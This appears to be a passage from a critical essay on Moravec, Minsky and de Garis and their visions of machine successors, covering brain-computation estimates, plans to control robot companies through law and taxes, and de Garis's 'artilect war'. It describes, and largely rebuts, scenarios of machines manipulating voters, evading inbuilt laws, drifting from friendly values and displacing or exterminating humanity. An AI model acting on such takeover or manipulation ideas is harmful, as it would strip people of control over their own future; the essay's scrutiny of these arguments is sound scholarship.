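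He checks the result with a calculation for the entire brain. This time he measures computing power in bits per second, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a device could move to next and dividing by the time the move takes. If the brain has 40 billion neurons, and each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, its power is 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 could carry out any of about 2²⁷ instructions every millionth of a second, which gives 27 million bits per second. He reduces this to 8.5 million because different instructions often lead to the same result. He puts the ratio of the brain's power to the PDP-10's at about a million, though 40 trillion divided by 8.5 million is nearly five million.

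This calculation assumes that neurons are simple switches, that the brain uses them efficiently, and that no important processing happens in the chemistry inside them. Moravec acknowledges that these assumptions are "not unassailable". His measure also counts variety but not usefulness, so forty billion switches flipping at random would score as high as a brain.

In the anthology essay, Moravec claims his two methods agree, since vision needs 100,000 computers and the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. But he gets the 100,000 by converting 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour, when the right figure is 36 million. Correcting the error raises the estimate to over a million computers for vision and about twelve million for the whole brain.

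Errors of this size have little effect on his dates. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, as he thought it had since the 1950s, a tenfold error delays the hardware by only five years.

### From fast computers to thinking machines

In 1978 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them, enough to match a brain, would have cost a billion dollars. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into washing machines and cars, and tenfold in the five years after that. At those prices, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a brain by about 1988.

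He gets from there to a machine that thinks by supposing that "software development keeps pace", because big computers make programming easier. He compares the problem to flight, where inventors with weak engines struggled, but with enough power "a shingle will fly" and designers can improve the wings later. The comparison understates the software problem. A shingle with an engine already flies, so its builder can see whether a change helps, whereas a very fast computer without a suitable program doesn't think even clumsily.

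Moravec is more convincing when he says that slow computers stop researchers from trying things. His robot program spent several minutes on each picture, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had worked, and any idea that slowed the program another tenfold was hopeless.

In an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if slow computers were holding AI back, researchers could have gained a great deal by pooling them. Moravec answered that he and others had done so over holidays, but that other users would not tolerate it as a routine way to control a robot. He estimated that giving all the equipment to one per cent of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but would probably have cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. His answer explains why researchers didn't routinely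 pool their computers, but it doesn't show that faster computers would have been enough.

Moravec also set dates by a method that didn't depend on prices. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another thirty years would bring "truly smart machines by 2010". The even spacing depends on his choice of milestones, and starting with seventeenth-century mechanical calculators would give a much later date.

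### Four generations of robot

From the early 1990s, Moravec divided the path to human-level machines into stages. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he describes four generations of general-purpose robot, each lasting about a decade, and imagines them making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen.

Moravec predicted that a robot of 2000–2010 would have roughly the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". If it banged its elbow while chopping beef, it would keep banging it until the owner moved the work or the manufacturer fixed the program. A robot of 2010–2020 would have several ways of doing each step, and the pleasure and pain signals Moravec had proposed in *Mind Children* would gradually teach it to use its other hand. By 2020–2030, robots as clever as monkeys would carry a working model of the kitchen and of themselves. They could rehearse a recipe many times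 in the model and get it right when they cooked it.

In the 2030s, engineers would join this model to a program that reasons. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, gives the example of a robot that hears that water is running in the bath, works out that the bath will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap. The same robot could follow an instruction as general as "make a smarter robot".

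Robots of the first two generations would inherit almost nothing from people beyond a list of chores and some likes and dislikes. The monkeylike robots would need to know what things are for and what people want. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, Moravec imagines asking one of them why there are candles on the table. It replies that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. A robot that understood this would have learned a small piece of human culture that children also learn at home.

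### How the dates moved

The later forecasts use a simpler estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 1999 article, Moravec says that the retina detects edges or movement about ten million times a second, and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he multiplies by that ratio and rounds up to 100 million MIPS. This is a hundred times his 1978 estimate of a million PDP-10s, which would have supplied one million MIPS. On his original price trend, the increase would delay the hardware by ten years. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

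| Source | First universal robots | Human-level machines |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, Analog essay, 1978 | no date | hardware in ten years, about 1988 |
| Moravec, anthology essay, 1978 | no date | by 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988, as Moravec recalled it in 1998 | no date | in forty years, about 2028 |
| Moravec, 1991, and Moravec, 1994 | 2000–2010 | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, preface of 1998 | by 2010 | in forty years, about 2038 |
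| Moravec, 1999 | perhaps by 2010 | by 2040, and past us well before 2050 |
| Moravec, 2003 | perhaps by 2020 | before 2050, or "possibly" within fifty years |

In Moravec's forecasts from 1988 to 2003, human-level machines stayed between about thirty-five and fifty years away. He attributes part of the early delay to the computers AI researchers used. As researchers gave up shared mainframes for smaller machines of their own, they worked with less powerful computers, even though computing was getting cheaper.

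In 1998 Moravec admitted that there were still none of the mobile household robots he had hoped for in 1988, because the early ones had failed to attract customers. He announced a new schedule with the words "this time for sure!" He expected small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, and by 2003 the Roomba was on sale for $200. But between 1999 and 2003 he pushed back his forecast for the first universal robots by ten years. He had guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

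On the 1994 timetable, 2026 falls in the decade of monkeylike robots, while on the 2003 timetable robots should be between lizards and mice in ability. The language models behind the chatbots of the 2020s don't fit this sequence. They learned to answer questions, write programs and reason in words mostly from human text, without first becoming competent robots. This agrees with Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier to mechanise than seeing and moving, but counts against his belief that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. It also supports his claim that machines will descend from us, since a system that starts with an enormous amount of human writing takes in far more of our culture than one that starts by learning to avoid obstacles.

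### A pension for everyone

In 1991, Moravec expected industry to move into space and leave the Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space", with people living on it. He did not explain who would pay the subsidy or why, but he tried to in his next essays.

Moravec begins with an economic problem that arises if robots run the farms and factories. People can still earn money by serving and amusing each other, but robots don't buy those services, so the money people spend on food and goods collects with the factory owners instead of returning as wages. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods nobody can afford. He expects voters to prevent this by taxing robot companies and using the money for pensions, while gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He likes the word "pension" because it suits "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". In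 Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he says more bluntly that "we will retire the entire human race".

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) looks for people who already live on others' work. His best examples are the Gulf states, where oil money pays foreigners to do much of the work and most citizens seem content. He adds that our ancestors prepared us well for leisure, since hunter-gatherers in a good spot could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon of fishing or berry picking. The Gulf states are a less reassuring model than he intends. Their citizens control the oil and the police, and the foreign workers are no cleverer than they are, whereas retired humanity would depend on robots that could outthink it at everything.

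Moravec wants people to control these workers through company law. A company can own property and sign contracts, but it has no right to life, and a government can fine it or dissolve it. Only people would ever have the vote. Because software would run the companies, people could also write the law into that software, perhaps including the entire body of corporate law. Moravec compares this to the "Laws of Robotics" in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid robots to harm humans. Such companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". If one went wrong anyway, the inbuilt laws would require the others to cut it off or use force against it. Anti-trust rules would make any company that grew too large split up.

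Some people would rather join the machines than retire. They could replace their bodies and brains with better artificial parts, but they would then have a robot's powers without its built-in law. Moravec would let people on Earth improve themselves within broad human limits and require anyone who wanted to go further to leave the planet. These ex-humans would give up their pensions, votes and the protection of the company police, and receive enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let each of them leave a copy behind, altered so that it preferred to stay. In space they would meet company branches whose parent firms had failed. Moravec calls both groups "Exes".

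### Grown children and ageing parents

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared people to aged parents who fade away. The pension adds to this comparison a period in which the children support their parents. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec still calls intelligent machines "children of our minds". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the summary of *Robot* on his website, he writes that "Some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents", and that people could likewise create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humanity "for a while".

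Moravec does not expect people to need this support forever. He writes that robots will take over our essential roles and that "rather quickly, they could displace us from existence." He is less alarmed by this than many others because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and thinks they give humanity its best chance of lasting into the distant future. "It behooves us to give them every advantage," he concludes, "and to bow out when we can no longer contribute."

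Here Moravec endorses the disappearance of people as well as the loss of their leading role, and he bases this directly on the claim that machines are our children. But good parents who give their children every advantage have no duty to disappear. A grandmother may hand over the family firm at seventy and live happily for another twenty-five years, and nobody thinks she should die because she no longer works there. Moravec could reply that she will die eventually, and that humanity could end just as peacefully if people stopped having children. But other people in her family will still be alive when she dies, whereas no people would be left after the last human generation.

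The comparison suits the tame machines even less. Moravec has few qualms about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Parents who raised a daughter to enjoy serving them, and never let her vote, would not be giving her every advantage. In the preview, Moravec says that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences, which are beyond our constraints. Those are the offspring he admires as humanity's real heirs, but they would have no duty to support anyone, and the machines that look after humanity would be its servants.

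Moravec's 1999 magazine article leaves out most of this. In it, he compares the people of the future to "today's comfortable retirees" and doesn't mention that humans might eventually go extinct.

### The limits of law and taxes

Moravec gives several reasons to doubt that people could keep control. He writes that communities that tax robot companies too heavily will drive them away, lose the revenue and learn "modesty of expectation". He doesn't say how much they would have to lower their expectations. If communities compete for companies, each has a reason to tax them slightly less than its neighbours do, and pensions could fall a long way. A minimum tax in every community would stop this, but in the 1970s Moravec thought a worldwide agreement to restrain technology would take a miracle.

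Companies would also learn to influence the people who are supposed to control them. To sell their products, they would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec discusses this as an effect on customers, but customers are also voters, and a company that could steer a woman's choice of holiday could presumably steer her opinion of corporate tax. Lawmakers could forbid this, but they would have to define manipulation in words that a superhuman lawyer couldn't get around. Moravec expects robot companies to find "creative interpretations of the laws" even with no desire to cheat, so the laws would need a period of adjustment. It is hard to see how voters could adjust them reliably if the companies were shaping what the voters wanted.

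Inbuilt laws would be weakest in space. Moravec thinks that companies cut off from Earth would rarely meet situations their laws covered, and that the laws would matter less as the companies redesigned themselves. Ex-humans would have no such laws. He also expects the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy". If the two economies started out equal, and the space economy doubled every year while Earth's doubled every two years, the space economy would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years. Moravec suggests that the tame companies could defend the planet, but they would have to hold off rivals whose lead kept growing.

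Among the Exes, an entity that fails to keep up is "likely to be eaten", and its neighbours use its materials and useful thoughts for their own goals. Moravec says this may routinely happen to humans who wait too long to leave Earth. He expects Exes to protect their basic principles by keeping them in a "constitution" that they rarely alter, and he thinks former companies would probably keep much of corporate law in theirs. But he expects these constitutions to evolve by natural selection, so a clause about looking after people would probably last only if it burdened an Ex very little or gave it some advantage.

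Moravec has in mind the advantage of a good reputation. Exes would live for a very long time and could remember billions of others, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. He also expects ex-humans to stay decent, and asks "why choose to become a psychopath?" Concern for reputation could well keep the peace among beings that have something to offer each other, but it would protect people on Earth only if Exes cared how their partners treated the weak. Human beings have long trusted each other in business while treating farm animals very badly.

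## Marvin Minsky's "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

Moravec expected people who stayed human to depend on the goodwill of machines, and he proposed uploading for anyone who would rather join the machines. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was mostly interested in this second option. His article in the October 1994 issue of Scientific American uses Moravec's phrase "mind-children", but much of it is about how people alive at the time might live longer and think better.

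*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* gives two different answers to the question in its title. The magazine printed the first under the title: "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology". Nanotechnology here means building things by placing each atom exactly where it is wanted. In this answer, we become the robots that inherit the Earth. Minsky gives the second answer in his last paragraph: "Yes, but they will be our children." This suggests that the robots will be our successors rather than ourselves, and Minsky never settles which of the two he means.

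### From ageing to machines

Minsky begins by noting that the average lifetime has risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in the United States of the 1990s, but the longest lives still seem to end at around 115. He attributes this limit to natural selection, which favours genes that help animals reproduce early and does little for adults whose young no longer need them. He suggests that humans live almost twice as long as other primates because human infants are so helpless that they need grandparents as well as parents to teach them how to survive.

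Minsky argues that curing one disease after another would not remove the limit on human lifespan, because cells make too many kinds of random mistakes. A computer can keep a spare copy of its most important programs and check the working copy against it. A body would need something similar, such as a catalogue of which cells belong where, but no animal has evolved one. He explains this by saying that such thorough error correction would also stop mutation, so the animal's descendants could not adapt. He therefore expects engineers to replace organs as they wear out. This would work for a heart, which acts as a pump, or a bone, which acts as a beam. But a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made her who she was, so engineers would have to work on the brain she already had.

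Minsky's other reason for changing the brain is that people learn slowly. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bellcore, reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took memory tests. Nobody sustained more than about two bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a person who studied for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would remember about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994. Memorising Shakespeare's complete works would take at least four years.

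These figures suggest that people learn slowly, but not that their brains fill up. Minsky says people will eventually need more brain capacity, yet he also says the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is more than 30,000 synapses for every bit of information learned in a lifetime, so someone could probably study for five hundred years and still have room. His argument for a new brain therefore supports increasing its speed much better than increasing its capacity. Even so, the experiments tested only what people could reproduce later, and Minsky admits that nobody has a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing.

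Minsky expects the changes to start with implants, perhaps connected through the corpus callosum as in one of Moravec's schemes, and to continue until engineers can replace every part of the brain. They would not have to copy every detail, because each system in the body tolerates much variation in its smaller parts. A replacement need only have the same important effects on the parts around it. He imagines a million construction machines, each adding a thousand components a second. Together they could build a device of a trillion components in about seventeen minutes, and one with as many components as the brain has synapses in a little over a day.

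### People who become machines, and machines that people make

Minsky accepts that all this amounts to "making ourselves into machines". He asks whether machines will replace us, and answers that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He prefers Moravec's suggestion that we think of future intelligent machines as our mind-children.

Moravec's phrase "mind children" does not fit the reason Minsky has just given. If people turn into machines, the machines are the same people, so there is no "them." A woman who replaces her hip, then her heart, and then her visual cortex a piece at a time has not had a child. Children are separate people from their parents, and even in a loving family they can disagree, for example over who inherits the house.

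The meaning of "mind-children" shifts more clearly the next time Minsky uses the phrase. He starts the paragraph with "replacement bodies and brains", which would belong to people who already exist. Two sentences later, he says we could design our mind-children to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us, and an hour as long as a lifetime. Later, he asks how many mind-children we should produce, and by then the phrase plainly refers to new beings.

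Minsky's closing claim that robots "will be our children" has to be considered separately for each group. People who gradually became machines and remained themselves would not be anyone's heirs. Minsky offers them "the option of immortality", and if they never died, there would be no inheritance to pass on.

But Minsky gave a reason to doubt that they would remain themselves. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls Minsky telling him in May 1993 that he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing. Minsky doubted that he ever could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then have become Ma and stopped being Minsky. Moravec's uploaded people, who end up remembering mostly other people's experiences, have the same problem. Whoever such a person finally became might reasonably be called a "child", but the original person would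 not have got the longer life she wanted.

The word "children" fits newly designed minds better, provided they inherit something from us. Being designed by people isn't enough, since that is true of any machine. Minsky told Horgan that a machine built on a correct theory of the mind would "start as a baby and grow up by seeing movies and playing with things". Such a machine would pick up human culture much as a child does. In the article, he says instead that new brains need not start with as little knowledge as ours. A mind that starts out with human knowledge could still be our cultural descendant. But it would also be a separate being with its own interests, and people would have good reason to ask how "they" would treat "us".

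The division could return even if nobody built such minds. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, an interview for the website Edge, Minsky (1998) predicts that "bit by bit we'll rebuild ourselves", but adds that most people probably won't bother, because they like themselves as they are. If so, most people would share the world with a minority who had made themselves far more capable. People who stayed as they were would have good reason to worry about a neighbour who thought a million times faster, whether that neighbour had been born human or built as a machine.

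### What the children should know, and who decides

Minsky asks what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide what they are like. He also raises questions about ordinary children, because he expects that parents will one day be able to "compose" a child instead of leaving its genes to chance. He thinks no popular system of ethics, humanist or religious, has proved adequate for such choices. He doesn't answer the questions, but he thinks that ethics should also cover the rights of larger entities such as cultures and sciences, and that people should be wary of any that can no longer grow.

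Who decides is the most urgent question, because the designers might not get a second chance. At the speed Minsky imagines, an hour for the designers would be the equivalent of a human lifetime for a mind revising its own character.

In the Edge interview, Minsky offers a theory of how children get their values, which he reached by thinking about machines that could learn goals. A hungry animal that gets food by pressing a lever learns a new way to reach a goal it already had. Minsky explains new goals, however, through the child's attachment to its parents. When someone the child is attached to praises it, the child feels pride and comes to value what it was doing for its own sake. If the same person scolds it, the child feels shame, and its intention becomes taboo.

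If engineers could build this into a machine, it would inherit values as well as knowledge, and the people who raised it would largely decide those values. It would be much more like a child than a machine that had only read a great deal would be. Like a child, it might not keep the values it was praised for.

The designers might also fail to say what they wanted. In an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that people who delegate responsibilities may not realise that their goals "have been misinterpreted" until it is too late to turn back. He also thought programmers are tempted to believe that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly, when their wishes may be much less definite.

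Minsky says very little about this danger in the 1994 article. In the magazine version, he writes that we must always "maintain control over" things that might be able to reproduce themselves, including us. In the version on his website, last modified in January 1997, he writes only that we must "take care when dealing with" such things. The later wording is closer to how parents treat grown children than to the permanent control that owners want over machines.

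It is unclear which wording came first. The web version includes a notice of "some minor revisions", so Minsky may have softened the sentence. But that version also repeats a passage about genes, as an unedited draft might, so the magazine's editors may have strengthened the original wording. Most of the other differences are small, and the final paragraph is the same in both versions.

### The audiences who did not want to live longer

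Before writing the article, Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups. He was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel human lives were already too long. They asked whether living for 500 years would be boring, what they would do with the time, and what would happen if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, and said the problems they had to solve could fill many centuries.

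The web version calls these conversations "informal polls", but Minsky doesn't report how many people took part or exactly what he asked them. He also reads a great deal into the answers. It seemed to him that people secretly feared they did not deserve such long lives, and he wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous. But someone who worries about outliving her friends has a good reason not to want such a long life, and it has nothing to do with what she deserves. Minsky could have answered that her friends might live longer too.

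He takes more seriously the objection that the old must die so that the young can clear away worn-out ideas. He replies that if humanity is approaching its intellectual limits, new people with the same sort of brain will also miss the larger ideas beyond those limits. This is a better argument for mind-children than for long life, since any sufficiently capable mind, old or new, could reach those ideas. His evidence for the limits is weak, however. He asks whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, or any recent playwright better than Euripides. Even if not, Einstein could explain far more about the world than Archimedes could, with much the same kind of brain, because he inherited two thousand years of other people's work.

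The polls also do not show whether the audiences would have welcomed machine successors, since a person content to live eighty years may still care a great deal about who comes afterward.

### Minsky in interviews

Minsky was blunter in conversation. He told Edge that people are "too shallow, slow, and ignorant", and told Horgan that we are "dressed up chimpanzees" who ought to grow instead of staying in our "present stupid state". When Horgan objected that discoveries made by machines would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist, and Horgan could find no sign that he was being ironic.

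The accusation is unfair. Horgan had said only that machine discoveries would belong to the machines, not that they mattered less because machines had made them. Regarding the machines as our children doesn't make their science ours. A mother can be delighted by her daughter's research without thinking that she did it herself.

Minsky's remarks need to be treated with some care as evidence. One of his former associates asked Horgan not to use an outrageous statement unless Minsky repeated it three times. His best-known remark about machine successors, that they might keep us as pets, also appears in different forms. In a passage about 1967, American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets."

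The version in Darrach's 1970 article for Life is a reporter's quotation, but in context the remark is a warning. Minsky was discussing computers that ran a country's economy or defences. If they got control, he said, people might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the same article, he predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which was far too early.

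Darrach also asked him whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. Minsky smiled and answered "And why not?", adding that the brain is just a computer "made out of meat". This suggests he was already comfortable with machine successors in 1970, even though he feared losing control of them. By 1994, that fear had almost disappeared from his account, though he had not explained how people would keep control.

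### The debt to evolution

Minsky comes closest to arguing for successors in the last lines of the article. He writes that we owe our minds to "the deaths and lives of all the creatures" that took part in evolution, and that our job is to make sure their work "shall not end up in meaningless waste". As an argument for building mind-children, this needs four steps:

1. Human minds exist because countless earlier creatures struggled, lived and died.
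2. People therefore have a duty not to let that struggle go to waste.
3. It would go to waste if intelligence died out or never got beyond the human level.
4. So people should produce successors that can take it further.

Minsky states the first two steps and leaves readers to supply the others.

The main objection is that past struggle creates no duty to produce successors. The word "owe" can mean only that one thing caused another. A man who missed a plane that crashed may owe his life to a traffic jam, but he isn't indebted to it. Our fish and early mammal ancestors were trying to eat, escape and breed, not to benefit us. Even people who have real benefactors don't usually acquire such a duty. A woman whose grandparents emigrated to give their family a better life may owe them gratitude, but few people would say she must therefore have children, or that her children must be cleverer than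 she is.

"Waste" has a similar problem, because work is wasted only if it fails to achieve some purpose. Minsky notes earlier in the article that biologists took a century to learn not to think of evolution as having goals. He wants engineers to bring explicit goals into the process from now on, but those goals can't give a purpose to what has already happened. The octopus in one of his own examples, which stops eating and starves after it spawns, leaves no unfinished task for anyone else to complete.

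If the debt existed, it would also extend much further than Minsky suggests. Beetles and bacteria have ancestries as long as ours, with at least as many deaths, so people would have as much reason to protect them as to build successors. And people could honour their debt to earlier creatures by carrying on as they are, unless human thought has reached its limits, and that claim is the weakest part of Minsky's case.

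A defender of Minsky could argue from the future instead of from the debt. Minds that can do science took billions of years to appear, and losing them might be terrible and permanent. Minsky said something like this in a Discover interview about a later book. When asked why anyone should make machines cleverer than people, he first mentioned old people who would need help with the housework and the vegetables. He then asked what would happen if the sun died or we destroyed the planet, and said that without better minds "our culture could disappear". This is the same as Moravec's argument from catastrophe, and it still gives people no reason to step aside.

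## Hugo de Garis and the quarrel over building superior machines

Hugo de Garis expected a war to start over the division of people and future machines into "us" and "them", which Minsky thought made little sense. An Australian who studied physics and mathematics, de Garis then spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. Like Moravec, he predicted that machines far cleverer than people would probably take over. But while Moravec called the machines our children and pictured a peaceful retirement beside them, de Garis called them gods and doubted that anyone could build them without a fight.

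De Garis calls a superior machine an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect". In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras", who would stop them. He also asked whether humanity might have a "moral duty" to begin the next phase of evolution, but left the question open.

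Twelve years later he had made up his mind. In *The Artilect War*, the manuscript of a book published in 2005, de Garis (2001) wrote that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy". By then he had renamed the Terras "Terrans" and added a third group called "Cyborgs". He expected the war to kill billions of people, which he called "gigadeath". He condensed the argument in a 2008 AI conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, where he wrote that Cosmists believe humanity's destiny is to be a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being.

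### Parents and children in the manuscript

The first six chapters of the manuscript, which set out the quarrel, mention parents and children fairly often, but seldom to describe humanity and its machines. Some of the "children" come from genetic algorithms, the programs imitating natural selection that de Garis worked with. Researchers use the word for the copies such a program makes of its best designs. De Garis also expects advanced artilects to be the "offspring" of simpler ones, going back to the artificial brains of his own day. In the 1989 essay, he wonders whether a newly evolved artilect would let its "parent" artilects switch it off if they judged it a failure. Much as in Butler's letter, people are not part of this family of machines.

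In these chapters de Garis twice calls people the parents of artilects. He first does so when he considers the objection that artilects would respect people because they would realise that people gave birth to them. He accepts that this might happen, but replies that nobody could be sure. He points out that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, although a mosquito is more intricate than anything twentieth-century engineers could build. The second time, he imagines Cosmists building artilects in secret and warns that the machines might turn against their human "parents". He puts the word in quotation marks, and soon afterwards calls the same people the machines' "masters".

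The mosquito comparison is a fair answer to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it is not much help in predicting what would probably happen, because people never learned anything from mosquitoes, while artilects might start with a great deal of human knowledge.

A third passage comes closest to Moravec. De Garis imagines enlarging his own mind to the size of an asteroid, which would completely swamp the original "I". Since his old self would in a sense have died, he asks, why not build the artilect from scratch and treat it "as though it were my own child"? But he doesn't say what this child would inherit from him. Elsewhere in these chapters, artilects mainly inherit the design of the human brain, which engineers would copy and artilects would then improve. De Garis says little there about human culture, the basis of Moravec's descent claim.

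Without that claim, de Garis can't ask people to be glad about artilects in the way parents are glad about their children. He has to argue that artilects would be so magnificent that people should want them to exist whether or not they are related to humans.

### Why artilects might not stay friendly

In the 1989 essay, de Garis accepts that engineers will build fairly intelligent machines that always obey. He worries about machines clever enough to redesign themselves, which he calls "Darwinian" artilects. Such a machine would try out changes to its own structure and keep the successful ones. It would need a standard to tell which were successful, and that standard would also be part of its structure. The machine would have nothing higher by which to judge its topmost standards, so if it changed those, it is unclear how it could tell whether the change was an improvement. For living things,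 the test is survival, and de Garis suspects that artilects may have no alternative to it.

Sympathy for people could then change like any other feature. Engineers could give the first artilects a moral code like Asimov's laws of robotics, but random changes might later alter their "moral circuits". If materials ran short, the artilects might decide to remove the inferior species that used the most. People couldn't check each change beforehand, because they would need better minds to do so.

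De Garis's argument is weakest in assuming that an artilect would experiment on its highest standards. It would have to judge any proposed change by the standards it already had, so if it cared about people, it would see becoming indifferent to them as a disaster. Most mothers would refuse a pill that made them happier but indifferent to their children, because of how they feel now. He partly avoids this objection by defining an artilect as beyond human control. His argument is a good reason not to build machines that alter their values at random, but it doesn't show that every self-improving machine must do so. A machine could still change its values by accident if it misjudged the effects of a new design.

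De Garis's second argument in the manuscript comes from his own work. The brain has about a quadrillion synapses, far too many for anyone to connect according to a plan. He generated a hundred random neural networks and tested each one, for example by how far it made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He copied the best with small random changes, then repeated the process hundreds of times. He usually didn't try to find out how the successful networks worked, because he needed only the score. He thinks engineers will have to build artilects the same way, so they won't be able to predict what the artilects will do. They could test each one in the factory, but a machine as clever as its testers might be dangerous during the test.

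This argument is better because it applies even to a machine that never changes its own values. It also applies to today's large neural networks. Engineers train them by calculating small adjustments instead of relying on random mutations, but they too improve a score without designing most of what happens inside. Still, the argument shows only that the builders couldn't rule out hostility, not how likely it is.

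### A trillion trillion times the brain

De Garis's belief that artilects would be godlike rests on an estimate of how fast matter can compute. In the conference paper, he estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, and that each connection signals at up to about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He then assumes that engineers will store one bit on a single atom, which he expected by about 2020, and flip it in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom's bit flips 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is 10³⁹ flips a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. The rounded figure is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times his figure for the brain.

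De Garis estimates that an artilect the size of an asteroid would perform 10⁵² bit flips a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate, but he doesn't show how he reached this number. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he had put the rate at 10⁵⁵, a thousand times higher.

Ordinary circuits packed this tightly would explode from the heat released by erasing information. De Garis therefore relies on reversible computing, in which the machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and runs the calculation backwards so that it erases nothing. In principle this can produce almost no heat, but the known methods require the circuits to switch slowly, whereas he wants every atom to flip in a femtosecond. His date was also much too early, since memory chips sold in 2020 still used a great many atoms for each bit.

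Even if the hardware worked, these figures wouldn't measure intelligence. De Garis admits that the best supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched his figure for the brain and were "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expects neuroscience to supply what is missing. Yet he still describes artilects as trillions of trillions of times cleverer than people, as if intelligence grew in proportion to speed.

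There is no reason to expect that. Suppose a computer finds the best combination of yes-or-no decisions by checking every combination. Each extra decision doubles the work, so a computer 10²⁴ times as fast could handle only about 80 more decisions in the same time. A cleverer method might do far better even on the slower computer. De Garis also appeals to quantum computers, which he says can compute 2ᴺ things at a time with N quantum bits. But measuring a quantum computer doesn't give all those results, and researchers know how to get a very large advantage from one only on certain kinds of problems.

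### The Cosmists' case

De Garis thinks the Cosmists' strongest argument is the "big picture". People live for about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, and on that scale they are nothing. Artilects could be immortal, travel among the stars and understand far more of the universe than people can. Building them would also give scientists who can't believe in traditional religions something to worship. He writes that to a Cosmist one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings.

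His other Cosmist arguments are mostly predictions. He expects people to be too curious to leave artilects unbuilt. Household robots, teaching machines and talking computers will become the world's largest industry, and millions of jobs will depend on making them cleverer. The United States and China will each be afraid to let the other have better robot soldiers. If these predictions are right, artilects would be hard to stop, but that isn't a reason to think they would be good.

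The big picture doesn't make artilects worth more than people either. An asteroid-sized artilect is also tiny beside a galaxy, so if size makes people insignificant, it makes artilects insignificant too. De Garis says that humanity's extinction wouldn't matter to the universe. But then a failure to build artilects wouldn't matter to it either, and it is hard to see why that would be a cosmic tragedy. If artilects matter because of what they could understand and enjoy, people matter for the same reason. De Garis's ratio of a trillion trillion people to one artilect seems to come from the switching figures, but nobody thinks a building full of fast computers is worth more than the people in the next street.

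De Garis makes a better argument with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. As a result, there will never be plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. If that is a tragedy, he suggests, it would also be a tragedy to stop evolution at the human level, even though artilects may wipe out billions of people, just as many-celled creatures ate vast numbers of bacteria.

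The story does show that something valuable can be lost even if nobody is there to miss it. But bacteria have no plans or families, and don't mind being eaten. They also survived the arrival of larger creatures and are still abundant. To match the choice de Garis describes, the alien would have to decide whether music was worth risking the lives of billions of people who wanted to go on living and could not understand the music. Someone could be sorry that the music would never exist and still refuse to take the risk.

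### Terrans, Cyborgs and the mother's baby

The Terrans mainly argue that nobody can show the risk of extermination to be zero, so the only safe course is never to build artilects. They also object that the Cosmists would be risking other people's lives. In 1989 de Garis had suggested that the Cosmists might move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and suffer the consequences themselves, though he saw that the artilects could come back. In the manuscript, the Terrans refuse to let the Cosmists build artilects anywhere in space.

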